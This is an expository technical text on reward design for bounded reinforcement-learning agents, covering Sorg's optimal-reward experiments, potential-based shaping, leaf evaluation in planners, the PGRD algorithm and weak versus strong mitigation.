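The agent's prior knowledge matters little in Chain, so the variance bonus has little chance to stand out there. Sorg's other test, Hunt the Wumpus, depends on such knowledge. The agent explores a four-by-four cave where a man-eating beast, the Wumpus, occupies an unknown square. Each square also has a 20% chance of containing a deadly pit. The agent can smell the Wumpus from a neighbouring square and feel a breeze next to a pit, but it cannot tell which direction either comes from. It has one arrow, and the game ends if it misses or is killed. Killing the Wumpus gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives a reward of −0.01. The cave changes after each game, so the agent cannot learn from dying.

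Over 500 games, the agent with the variance bonus averaged 0.508 per game. Without a bonus, the average-model planner scored 0.266. It walked in a straight line until it felt a breeze and then usually shot towards the largest unexplored area. The two count-based bonuses raised the score only to 0.293 and 0.291. BOSS planned as if it could choose where the Wumpus was, so it turned and fired immediately, which lowered its score to 0.183.

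The count bonus fails here because it rewards an unfamiliar action even if the agent can't learn anything from it. When this bonus had a large weight, the agent spent most of its time on safe, useless actions such as turning in circles. The variance bonus instead depends on what the agent would learn, including what a breeze in one square implies about several others. It also worked well over a wide range of weights. The variance bonus was still imperfect, since the agent sometimes kept looking for pits after locating the Wumpus. Sorg did not report the score of a Bayes-optimal player, so the share of the loss that the bonus recovered is unknown.

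The bonus reduces the computation needed for planning, but the agent still has to maintain its belief. If the starting square is safe, there are 15 possible positions for the Wumpus and $2^{15}$ possible arrangements of pits, which combine to give about half a million possible caves. In a larger world, maintaining such a belief could itself take too much computation.

### Too little time to learn to fish

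A Q-learner has no explicit belief about its environment, so it cannot use the variance bonus. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait experiment, the designer instead changes the reward the Q-learner gets for eating each kind of food. The world is a six-by-six grid with barriers, with an endless supply of worms in the top right corner and of fish in the bottom right corner. The agent can move in four directions, pick up a worm, or eat. The designer's reward is 0.04 for eating a worm and 1 for eating a fish, but the agent can eat a fish only if it has carried a worm there as bait. It can carry one worm at a time, and if it eats the worm on the way, it has to go back for another.

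Eating worms is easy to learn, because the agent only has to find their corner and stay there. Fishing is more productive but takes about 12,000 steps to learn. Sorg therefore varied the agent's lifetime from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and looked for the best reward for each lifetime. Each reward consisted of three numbers, for having just eaten a fish, having just eaten a worm, and every other step. The search covered about 59,000 combinations.

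| Lifetime in steps | Best reward for a worm | Best reward for a fish | Main food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12,000 | Small and positive | None | Worms |
| 12,000 to 25,000 | Large and positive | Large and negative | Worms |
| 26,000 or more | Large and negative | Large and positive | Fish |

For lifetimes in the middle range, the best reward reverses the designer's ranking of fish and worms. The agent has time to learn to fish but not to benefit from it, so the reward keeps it away from the fish. Arithmetic shows why the best reward changes when it does. Eating a worm on every step for 26,000 steps is worth 1,040. An agent that starts fishing at step 12,000 has 14,000 steps left, so it needs a fish every 13 or 14 steps to match that total.

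For comparison, Sorg gave other agents the designer's reward plus a constant, using the best constant for each lifetime. Like the aspiration level in the work of Dubey and colleagues, the constant affects only early exploration. These agents switched from eating worms to fishing only when lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps. No constant removes the temptation to eat the bait, because eating a worm always earns 0.04 more than carrying it for another step. The best reward for long lifetimes gives less for eating a worm than for eating nothing, so the agent learns to fish much sooner.

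The reversal in the middle range gained the designer little. For lifetimes up to 25,000 steps, the best reward was only slightly better than the designer's numbers with the best constant. The gain rose sharply at 26,000 steps and settled at about the value of 450 fish for lifetimes above 40,000. Most of the benefit therefore came from punishing the agent for eating worms in lifetimes where its reward and the designer's both rated fish above worms.

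The best reward also depended on how the agent explored. The Q-learner took a random action on 10% of steps, and one random action in six is to eat, so on a ten-step walk it would keep its bait about 85% of the time. If half of its actions were random, it would do so only 42% of the time. Sorg found that more random exploration made fishing worthwhile only in longer lifetimes. This suggests that an agent that explored less randomly, or that learned a model and planned with it, might learn to fish sooner without a new reward. Sorg did not compare such improvements to the learner with the new rewards.

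### A reward for height

In their 2010 paper, Sorg and colleagues compared changing the reward with changing the learner. They used Acrobot, a standard problem that they had not designed. A two-link arm hangs from a fixed joint, and the agent can apply a turning force only at the joint between the links. The agent has to swing the arm's tip to one link's length above the fixed joint. The designer's reward is −1 per step until the tip gets there, and the score is the total of this reward over 50 attempts.

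The state consists of two angles and two speeds that vary continuously, so the Q-learner cannot keep a separate entry for each state. Instead, it divides the range of each measurement into $k$ intervals and combines 48 overlapping divisions of this kind. A larger $k$ lets the agent represent finer differences between states, but it learns more slowly because experience in one state carries over to fewer others.

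The new reward was a constant plus a multiple of the tip's height $h$, which runs from −1 to 1, with the goal at 0.5. The best version was roughly $-0.1 + h$ at every resolution $k$. With this reward, the agent needed fewer steps at every resolution tested except $k = 2$, where its estimates were too crude to use the height. From many starting values of $k$, changing the reward helped more than choosing a better $k$. A designer who has already tuned the learner may therefore still gain from a new reward.

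Rewarding height helps because the agent gets information on every step instead of having to reach the goal by chance first. But the designer has to know that height matters for the task. The reward is also positive whenever $h$ is above 0.1, and reaching the goal ends the attempt, so an agent that could keep the tip just below the goal would collect more reward by never finishing. The learners in the experiment still finished sooner with this reward than with the designer's reward.

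### Bonuses that fade and rewards that last

The variance bonus and the rewards in Fish-or-Bait both help an agent with a limited ability to learn, but their long-run effects differ. As the agent learns, the variance bonus and bonuses based on $1/n$ shrink towards zero, leaving only the designer's reward. The rewards for fish, worms and height never change, so the agent pursues them for as long as it runs.

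A fading bonus suits an agent whose only problem is that it does not yet know enough. It does little harm if the agent has more time than the designer expected, but a lasting reward is riskier. In Fish-or-Bait, an agent with the best reward for a lifetime of 25,000 steps would keep eating worms for 0.04 each if it lived longer, while an agent with the best reward for 26,000 steps was already earning more per step from fish.

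But some limits don't go away with experience. The bird that could not see the worm could never learn an adequate model, so it always needed the inverse-recency reward. Sorg and colleagues point out that earlier work on exploration bonuses aimed at fast convergence, while their birds did best when they never stopped exploring. The reward in Dark Room combined a fading bonus with a lasting penalty.

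Even a temporary problem can require a long-lasting reward. In the food-box experiment, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps. Singh and colleagues argue that potential-based shaping would be of limited use there because its effect wears off as the agent learns. A reward for opening boxes helps only if it keeps the agent opening them until the food arrives.

A bonus that the designer expects to fade may also persist. If the agent gets a reward for seeing things it cannot predict, it will never stop watching a television that changes channels at random. Lidayan and colleagues explain this failure by defining the value of information as the extra return that a Bayes-optimal learner expects because of what it has learned. Watching the television provides plenty of new information, but none that increases the expected return.

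Lidayan and colleagues also found a condition that guarantees a bonus will lose its influence. Let $\phi$ be a score computed from the agent's whole history, such as the number of different actions it has tried. The bonus at each step is $\gamma$ times the new value of $\phi$, minus the old value. If $\phi$ never falls and has an upper limit, it can rise noticeably only a limited number of times. Eventually the bonus is almost the same whatever the agent does, so the policy that maximises the combined reward is nearly optimal for the designer.

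In one experiment, agents chose among 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10. An agent with a bonus for the number of different levers it tried explored more than an agent without one, then settled on the rewarding lever. Another agent, with a bonus for variety in its last ten pulls, kept switching between the rewarding lever and the others because variety continued to earn the bonus.

In Mountain Car, a small car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to reach a flag on the hillside. The designer's reward is −1 per step. When Lidayan and colleagues added a reward for distance from the bottom of the valley, the car travelled further at first, but then learned to avoid the flag because reaching it ended the extra reward. The Acrobot reward had the same flaw in principle. A fading bonus, with $\phi$ as a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far, helped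 the car learn to reach the flag sooner than it did without a bonus, and did not teach it to avoid the flag.

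## Reward shaping, leaf evaluation and unrestricted reward design compared

A bonus added to the designer's reward can backfire, as it did when the Mountain Car learner avoided the flag to keep its extra reward. Designers can guard against this with potential-based shaping, a form of bonus that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. For a planner with limited depth, they can also leave the reward alone and use leaf evaluation, which adds an estimate of future reward at the last state the planner reaches. These two methods have the same effect on a planner. An unrestricted reward improves the performance of some agents that neither method can help.

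### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

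Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a short row of positions with the goal at the right-hand end. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every step to the right, a step right gives 2 and a step left still gives −1, so going right and then left gives a net reward of 1. An agent that does this forever collects more reward than one that reaches the goal. Subtracting 3 for every step to the left fixes this, because the round trip again gives −2, as it did before the bonus.

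### Why the added terms cancel

Potential-based shaping applies the same remedy to any environment. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state, and adds its discounted change to the reward for each step:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition preserves the optimal policy, whatever the potential. The reason is that the added terms cancel along any path. Over three steps they come to

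$$\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\bigr] + \gamma\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\bigr] + \gamma^2\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\bigr] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

In the discounted sum of shaping rewards along a path, the potentials of all states between the first and the last cancel. As the path gets longer, discounting shrinks the last state's term towards zero, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent cannot change the state it starts from, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change. In a task that ends, the designer has to give the final states a potential of zero to get the same result.

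Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the rewards, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who knows nothing more about the environment therefore has no other safe choice.

The cancellation holds however capable the agent is. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, point out that it holds for every path, so it also preserves the ranking among the policies of an agent that has no memory and sees only its surroundings. Shaping therefore can only affect which policy such an agent finds, and cannot raise the score of the best policy it can reach.

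### A head start for a Q-learner

For a Q-learner with a table, shaping has the same effect as changing the table's starting values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a learner that receives the shaping reward in addition to the designer's reward with one that receives only the designer's reward, but whose table entries each start higher by the potential of the entry's state.

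Suppose the agent moves from a state with potential 2 to a state with potential 5 and gets no reward from the designer. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the shaped learner's entry goes from 0 to $0.1 \times (0.9 \times 5 - 2) = 0.25$. The other learner's entry starts at 2, and its entries for the next state start at 5. Its update is also $0.1 \times (0.9 \times 5 - 2)$, so the entry rises to 2.25. After any sequence of experiences, matching entries in the two tables still differ by exactly the potential of their state. That difference is the same for all actions in a state, so a learner behaves identically with either table if its rule for choosing actions uses only the gaps between their values, as nearly all the usual rules do.

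This explains why Singh and colleagues expected the effect of shaping to wear off, because starting values matter less as experience accumulates. It also means a poor potential can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that a learner may take exponentially long to first reach a goal if the starting values are too low, but that optimistic values keep this time polynomial in a deterministic environment.

Even the ideal potential may need adjusting. If $\Phi$ equals the optimal value of each state, an optimal action has a shaped value of zero and every other action has a negative one. A learner whose table starts at zero then gives the same value to an optimal action it has tried and a bad action it hasn't, so it keeps trying bad ones. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, showed in a 25-by-25 grid that slightly pessimistic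 starting values solve this problem, because the value of the first optimal action the learner tries then rises above all the others. They also looked for ways to get the same benefit by adapting the potential, since starting values are not always easy to set.

### Leaf evaluation is shaping in another form

Leaf evaluation is much older than shaping. Sorg traces it to Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess. With leaf evaluation, a planner of depth $d$ adds $\gamma^d L(s_d)$ to the return of each plan, where $L(s_d)$ estimates the reward still available from the last state $s_d$.

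Now suppose the designer gives the planner a shaping reward with $L$ as the potential. Over $d$ steps, the shaping terms cancel as before and leave

$$\sum_{t=0}^{d-1}\gamma^t R_O(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \;+\; \gamma^d L(s_d) \;-\; L(s_0)$$

The first two terms are the return with leaf evaluation. The third depends only on the state where planning starts, so it is the same for every plan. Therefore, for every leaf evaluation there is a shaping reward that ranks plans identically, and vice versa. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011) proved this lemma in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*. An approximate planner could still respond differently to a leaf evaluation and its matching shaping reward, but the planners they studied do not.

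Leaf evaluation would correct the depth-8 planner that stayed put for 0.001 per step instead of walking eight steps to a reward of 1 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the optimal value is 92.3 at the start and 93.2 one step along the way. If $L$ equals the optimal value, even a planner of depth 1 values walking at $0.99 \times 93.2 = 92.3$ and staying at $0.001 + 0.99 \times 92.3 = 91.4$, so it walks. With shaping instead, walking is worth 0 and staying is worth −0.92, so the gap between walking and staying is the same as with leaf evaluation.

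A planner whose only fault is limited depth acts optimally if its leaf values are the optimal state values, because it calculates everything within its search exactly and the leaf values supply what lies beyond. An unrestricted reward therefore cannot do better for such an agent. But knowing those values for every state amounts to having solved the task. If the leaf values are off by up to $\varepsilon$, the loss is at most $2\gamma^d\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ by Singh and Yee's argument, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $d = 8$ is about 185 times $\varepsilon$.

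### Two paths to the same place

Sorg and colleagues then showed that an unrestricted reward can give an agent preferences that leaf evaluation and shaping cannot. Suppose an agent can go from state 1 to state 3 through either state 2 or state 4, in two steps each way, and the designer's reward is zero on both paths. Leaf evaluation adds $\gamma^2 L(s_3)$ to both paths and shaping adds $\gamma^2 L(s_3) - L(s_1)$ to both, so the agent remains indifferent whatever $L$ is. A reward of −1 for entering state 4 makes the agent go through state 2.

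The courier with two routes to the same building has a problem of this kind. It wrongly expects the dark passage to take 6 minutes, and a charge of 5 for entering makes it take the 10-minute way round. To turn the charge into potential-based shaping, the designer would give the passage a potential of −5. The courier would then lose 5 on entering and get 5 back on leaving, so it would compare 6 with 10 again and enter the passage. No other potential would work either, because the courier plans the whole trip and the added terms cancel in its predictions, even though those predictions are wrong. For the same reason, shaping could not have kept the bird out of the dark room, since that bird planned with effectively unlimited depth.

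### Errors inside the search

Planners for large problems seldom examine every possible outcome, so they make mistakes before they reach the last state. Sparse Sampling, a method from 1999, draws a fixed number of random outcomes for each action instead of considering them all. With few samples the estimates are noisy, and the planner tends to overrate the action it picks, as it does with an inaccurate model. Suppose two actions each lead to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, so both are worth 0.5. With two samples of each, the higher of the two sample averages has an expected value of 0.69. The planner picks the highest estimate at every layer, so a deeper search compounds the error.

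UCT, which plans by simulating possible futures, saves more computation by searching selectively. In each situation it favours actions with a high average return so far, and it adds a bonus for those it has simulated least. This bonus affects only the simulations and is separate from the agent's reward. UCT estimates an action's value as the average return of the simulations that included it. That average includes early simulations in which UCT was still trying bad moves, which causes an error Sorg calls search control bias.

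For example, suppose a first move leads to a square with four further actions, where one earns 1 and the others earn nothing. The move is worth 1, but after UCT has tried each further action once, the move's average is 0.25. Another first move that reliably earns 0.5 looks twice as good. With enough simulations, UCT would concentrate on the good action and the average would approach 1, but it may have to choose a first move before then. A bonus of 0.5 for the step into the square would correct the ranking. Leaf values can't do this directly, because they depend only on where a simulation ends.

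### Marble Maze

Sorg and colleagues tested this in random five-by-five mazes with eight pits and with the start and goal in opposite corners. The designer's reward was 1 for reaching the goal. The agent returned to the start after reaching the goal or falling into a pit. In the first experiment, each move had a 0.2 probability of carrying the agent sideways instead.

The agents used Sparse Sampling with two samples per action. The researchers tuned two kinds of reward with an algorithm that adjusts the reward while the agent acts. One was unrestricted, with a separate number for every combination of state, action and next state. The other was potential-based, with one number per state, and so was equivalent to leaf evaluation. For leaf values, they also tried the exact optimal values and values the agent learned in the ordinary way from the designer's reward.

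The unrestricted rewards did better than the tuned and the learned leaf values at every depth, and brought the agents close to optimal behaviour. With the designer's reward alone, planning deeper helped a little. But with the exact optimal values at the leaves, a planner of depth 1 outperformed a planner of depth 3. The optimal values already contain all the information about the future that a planner needs, so looking three steps ahead instead of one only adds two more layers of sampling error between those values and the decision.

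The second experiment used UCT with 100 simulations per decision. Moves never failed, which removed sampling error but left search control bias. Unrestricted rewards again led to near-optimal behaviour at every depth tested, up to 15. Tuned leaf values worked better at depth 5 than at depth 15, where a simulation has more chances to go wrong before reaching the leaf. At depth 5 they also outperformed the exact optimal values. The best leaf values for a limited planner can therefore be inaccurate predictions, because tuning can compensate for some of the planner's other errors.

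However, these mazes give the unrestricted reward a large advantage. A table with a number for every state and action can represent $R_\pi$, the reward that dictates a whole policy. Tuning may have moved the table towards such a reward, which would explain the near-optimal behaviour at every depth. The experiment shows that unrestricted rewards can overcome errors inside the search, but not whether they did so by correcting the planner or by replacing it.

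### Othello

Sorg's dissertation compares the two kinds of reward more fairly in Othello, a board game with an estimated $10^{28}$ positions, far too many for a table. Both kinds had the same 64 adjustable weights, one for each square of the board. A position's score is the sum of the weights of the squares the agent occupies, minus those of the squares its opponent occupies. After every move, the unrestricted version added the new position's score to the reward, while the potential-based version added the new score minus the old one. In a simulated game, the unrestricted version therefore counts every position along the way, while the potential-based version counts only the position where the simulation ends.

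The agent always played black and used UCT with 100 simulations per move. Its opponent was another UCT program that planned to the same depth and used the designer's reward, which gives 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. Sorg also tested leaf values learned from a million games in which a simple program played against itself.

At depth 2 the unrestricted reward had no advantage, because such short simulations allow little search control bias. At depth 16, about a quarter of a game, it outperformed every kind of leaf evaluation. At depth 32 the best unrestricted reward and the best leaf values did not differ significantly. Sorg suspects that 100 simulations are too few for sequences that long, so the bias overwhelms both methods. He expects the advantage to return with more simulations, but did not test this.

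The opponents differed between depths, so Sorg also had the depth-16 agent with the unrestricted reward play the depth-2 opponent. It scored about 0.94 per game, compared with 0.88 for the depth-2 agent with self-play leaf values. These two agents differ in search depth as well as in whether they use the unrestricted reward or leaf values. Simulating 16 moves instead of 2 takes up to eight times as much computation, and Sorg does not say how the depth-16 agent would have scored against that opponent with leaf values. The depth-16 match is cleaner evidence because only the form of the reward or leaf values varied.

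At depths 16 and 32, leaf values learned in the ordinary way during play improved the agent at first and then made it worse. Sorg attributes this to the learning method, which optimizes the accuracy of future reward predictions without accounting for how the planner will use them, so any early success was partly luck. The rewards and leaf values he tuned directly for the agent's score did not deteriorate in this way.

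### A learned bonus in Atari games

*Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) extended this work to 25 Atari games. A neural network took the last four screens as input and computed a bonus for each action, which UCT added to the change in the game's score. UCT ran 100 simulations of 100 frames each. After training for at most 5,000 episodes or a million steps on each game, the bonus significantly improved UCT's score in 18 of the 25 games.

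Calculating the bonus raised the time per decision from 200 to 300 milliseconds, so Guo and colleagues also tested UCT without the bonus at about 300 milliseconds, using the extra time to run either simulations twice as long or twice as many simulations. In 15 of the 18 games, UCT with the bonus still outscored both alternatives. In Q\*Bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, UCT scored 2,706 with the designer's reward, 6,444 with longer simulations and 47,599 with the bonus. A player who falls off the pyramid loses a life only after many frames, and the network had learned to penalise moves that led over the edge. In Asterix, however, UCT scored 99,728 with longer simulations and 60,353 with the bonus.

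The equal-time comparison leaves out the training, which the designer has to repeat for each game. Guo and colleagues also did not test leaf evaluation, so their results show that a learned reward can be a better use of time than more search, but not that the reward had to be unrestricted.

### Shaping for agents with a limited view

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested potential-based shaping on agents that had no memory and could see only part of their surroundings, either a seven-by-seven or a five-by-five area. The agents had to cross a small grid through a single gap in a barrier, which was a wall in one task and a line of deadly lava in the other. They learned with PPO, a common algorithm that adjusts the policy directly.

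One potential measured the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other the shortest path around obstacles. Both used a map that the agents could not see. The table gives the average success rate over all of training, with ten runs for each entry.

| Barrier and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7×7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5×5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
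| Wall, 7×7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5×5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Shaping helped where the unshaped agents had trouble finding the gap and the potential pointed to it. With a wall and the wider view, the unshaped agents already did well. With a wall and the narrower view, the straight-line potential slowed learning significantly. The average for the shortest-path potential was lower still, because three of the ten runs went round in loops and never learned, but with so few runs the difference was not significant. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the shaping terms made long episodes look too attractive during training. When they shifted the potential to reverse this effect, two of ten new runs still failed, so the cause remains unknown.

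Shaping also increased deaths early in training. With the wider view, 22.5% of early training episodes ended in lava without shaping, compared with 53.3% with the straight-line potential. The potential rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, but lava also ends the episode, so its potential must be 0 too. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava therefore earns an immediate 0.5 in the straight-line version, while the best ordinary step earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping terms add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying never becomes the best policy. The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid lava while it is learning.

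For comparison, the researchers gave agents a bonus for moving closer to the goal but no penalty for moving away, the same mistake as with the bicycle. All 20 runs failed, and the trained agents went in loops in almost every episode.

An accurate potential does not guarantee faster learning either. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) tested PPO in a trading game whose optimal values can be calculated. With those values as the potential, the average payoff improved in only three of five pairs of runs, and rewards varied about 75% more from step to step. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews the theory and draws the same distinction between safety and benefit. It partly explains the benefit by noting that if shaping leaves few decisions between an action and an informative reward, learning time can depend on the size of a critical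 region of the environment instead of the whole.

### Giving up the guarantee

Many current designers do not use exact shaping. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which studies language models that navigate websites, argues that a true potential is rarely available in environments this complex. It therefore rewards progress instead, even though the theorem may no longer apply. Rewards written by language models usually lack the guarantee too. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the rewards it generated do not have the required form. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone prevents the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but can still change which course of action the agent prefers. A bonus on every step is riskier because it can make the agent put off finishing.

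Devidze (2024), in the dissertation *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looks for a compromise. He treats preserving the optimal policy as one desirable property of a reward, alongside being informative and easy to interpret. In one of his methods, an expert who knows the optimal policy keeps adapting the reward to the learner's current behavior. This fits the reward to a particular agent, as in the optimal reward problem, but it requires someone to have already solved the task.

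In the courier example, shaping would leave the route unchanged, while the unrestricted charge of 5 gains 30 per trip for the limited courier and loses 4 per trip for one that can keep track of its position. If the designer expects to improve the courier later but cannot change its reward then, the charge is still worthwhile as long as the limited courier makes at least 12% of the trips. Shaping could easily be the better choice if the error were smaller or the charge did more harm to the capable courier.

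## What it costs to find a better reward

A designer who searches for a better reward uses computation that could have gone into a better agent. In Fish-or-Bait, Sorg compared about 59,000 rewards, each over at least one full simulated lifetime. For lifetimes of 50,000 steps, that comes to about three billion steps, while the agent needs only about 12,000 to learn to fish. A designer with a simulator good enough for this search could instead have trained one Q-learner in it for as long as necessary, then given the agent the Q-table it learned.

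The objection is weaker when the search for a reward and the agent run on different machines. A robot may have only a few milliseconds to choose each action, however many computers the designer has in the laboratory. The designer cannot use laboratory time to make the robot plan more deeply, but can use it to find a reward that makes shallow planning work better. The designer could also use that time to train a policy or improve the leaf values, so a new reward still has to be compared with these alternatives.

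### Adjusting the reward while the agent acts

Testing every candidate reward separately is wasteful, because an agent's behaviour with one reward contains information about how it would behave with a slightly different one. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) used this information to improve a reward within a single agent's lifetime. Their algorithm, Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), tuned the rewards in Marble Maze and Othello.

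PGRD treats the planner as a policy whose adjustable parameters are the reward's coefficients. The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as a bonus for neglected places, and $\beta$ is the list of weights. At each step the agent plans to its usual depth, which gives every available action a value $Q(a)$. It then takes action $a$ with probability

$$\mu(a) = \frac{e^{\tau Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\tau Q(b)}}$$

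The number $\tau$ sets how strongly the agent favours the better actions. Sorg and colleagues used $\tau = 100$, so an action whose value is 0.05 higher than another's is about 150 times as likely to be chosen. The agent needs some randomness because PGRD works with small changes. If the agent always took the best action, a small change in a coefficient would usually have no effect and occasionally make the agent switch actions.

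Next, the algorithm works out how much each coefficient contributes to each action's value. Let $\phi(o,a)$ be the list of feature values for taking action $a$ after observation $o$. The derivatives follow nearly the same recursion as the values themselves:

$$\nabla Q_d(o,a) = \phi(o,a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} \hat T(o' \mid o,a)\, \nabla Q_{d-1}(o',b^*), \qquad \nabla Q_0 = 0$$

Here $b^*$ is the action the planner ranks highest after $o'$. The result is the discounted amount of each feature that the agent expects to collect along its plan. The agent can calculate it in the same pass through the planning tree that it uses to calculate the values.

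The agent then acts, receives the designer's reward $r_O$ and updates two lists of numbers:

$$z \leftarrow \xi z + \tau\Bigl[\nabla Q(a) - \sum_b \mu(b)\,\nabla Q(b)\Bigr], \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + \alpha\,(r_O\, z - \lambda\beta)$$

The bracket compares the features behind the chosen action with the average over all actions. The 2010 paper omits the weights $\mu(b)$ by mistake, but Sorg's dissertation includes them. The list $z$ is a fading record of these comparisons, so a reward can also credit earlier steps. The number $\xi$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the record fades, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $\lambda$ keeps the coefficients from growing without limit.

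Suppose a bird rates left and right equally, so it picks each with probability 0.5. The plan that starts with left would collect 0.9 of the bonus for neglected places, and the plan that starts with right would collect 0.5. If $z$ was zero and the bird goes left, the entry of $z$ for this bonus becomes $100 \times (0.9 - 0.7) = 20$. If the step also brings a worm, worth 1 to the designer, the bonus's coefficient rises by 0.06 at a learning rate of 0.003. If the bird had found the worm by going right, the coefficient would have fallen by 0.06.

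Sorg and colleagues proved that the coefficients converge under certain conditions, mainly that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, $\lambda$ is positive, the agent's model is fixed, and the agent's long-run behaviour does not depend on where it starts. The coefficients typically converge to a local optimum, where no small change to the reward would help, although a very different reward might be much better. The experiments used a constant learning rate and $\lambda = 0$, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them.

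The main test used a version of the worm grid in which one move in ten fails and planning seven steps ahead is enough. When the reward had a separate coefficient for each combination of observation and action, 324 in all, birds with every planning depth approached the best possible rate of eating within 5,000 steps. An exhaustive search could not cover that many coefficients. When the reward had only four coefficients, including one for places the bird had not visited recently, birds that planned four to six steps ahead got close to the best rate sooner. Birds that planned less deeply levelled off below it, because no reward with those four coefficients was good enough for them.

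In another test, the birds had a fixed model of the grid that left out the walls. PGRD with the 324 coefficients still brought them to the best rate, but learning took more than ten times as long. The bird that planned only one step ahead learned fastest because it never used the model. At that depth, an action's value is just its reward, and PGRD becomes an ordinary policy-gradient method, which adjusts the agent's preferences among actions directly. A designer with such a bad model would have done better to drop the planner than to correct for the model's errors through the reward.

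PGRD removes the need for thousands of lifetimes, but each decision takes more computation because the planner has to carry a list of numbers through its tree instead of a single number. The extra work grows in proportion to the length of the list. If the planner chooses among five actions and examines every sequence separately, one more step of depth multiplies the work by at least five. Four coefficients therefore add less work than one extra step of planning, while 324 could add as much as three or four extra steps. Sorg and colleagues also tuned $\alpha$ and $\xi$ separately for each depth, which took many trial lifetimes that the learning curves do not include.

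### Weak and strong mitigation

Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, drew the distinction that the objection calls for. A reward shows weak mitigation if the agent scores higher with it than with the designer's reward, whatever the reward cost to find. The gains in Dark Room and Fish-or-Bait are weak mitigation. Strong mitigation requires that the designer still gains when the search for the reward has to come out of the agent's own budget:

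$$\max_{\theta\,:\,\text{cost}(C,\theta)\le B} J(C,\theta) \;>\; \max_{\theta\,:\,\text{cost}(\theta)\le B} J(R_O,\theta)$$

$B$ is the budget, such as the computing time allowed per decision, and $C$ is the part of the agent that looks for a better reward. On both sides, the designer chooses the settings $\theta$, such as planning depth, that make the best use of the budget. The agent on the right uses its whole budget to plan with the designer's reward. The agent on the left must also run $C$ within the same budget, so it usually has to plan less deeply.

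Bratman and colleagues note that weak mitigation can still be worthwhile if the designer uses the reward for long enough to spread out the computation spent finding it. The Atari study by Guo and colleagues, who used PGRD to train a neural network, suggests how long that might be. Training lasted up to a million steps per game. If each step was one decision of 300 milliseconds, a million steps took about 83 hours, not counting the time to update the network. Spread over a million later decisions, this training time adds 300 milliseconds to each. Spread over 100 million, it adds 3 milliseconds. Guo and colleagues' equal-time comparison left out the training time, so it shows only weak mitigation.

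### A critic that chooses rewards for an actor

To test for strong mitigation, Bratman and colleagues split the agent into an actor and a critic. The actor is an ordinary planner that maximises whatever reward the critic currently gives it. At each step, the critic observes the environment and the actor's internal state and picks a reward. The actor plans with that reward and acts, and the critic then receives the designer's reward and learns from it. For the critic, choosing a reward is an action, and the actor is part of the environment.

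This gives the critic its own exploration problem, because it has to try unfamiliar rewards to find out whether they are good. The effects of a reward also take time to appear. A reward that sends the actor to a distant corridor looks bad until the actor arrives, and by then the critic may have switched to another reward, which gets the credit instead. One critic, an existing algorithm called AtEase, therefore keeps each reward in place for a while before judging it. If every reward's long-run score becomes clear within some finite time, an agent with this critic eventually does nearly as well as if it had started with the best reward on the list. PGRD can also serve as a critic, since it adjusts coefficients continuously while the actor plans.

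The researchers ran each agent with a range of planning settings and compared the agents' best scores for a given amount of computing time per decision. The scores covered the whole run, which was 20,000 steps in the corridor tasks, so they included the time when the critic was trying bad rewards. The two-level agent did better than the ordinary planner when computing time was short, but worse when the ordinary planner had enough time to plan well by itself.

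| Task | Planner | Critic | Two-level agent did better below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small corridors | Depth-limited, 3 to 11 steps | AtEase or PGRD | about 0.22 ms per decision |
| Larger corridors with pits | UCT, given a correct model | AtEase or PGRD | about 8 ms |
| Corridors joined by dark rooms | UCT, given a wrong model | PGRD | about 2 ms |
| Taxi | TDPlanning, given a model | Q-learning | about 4 ms |

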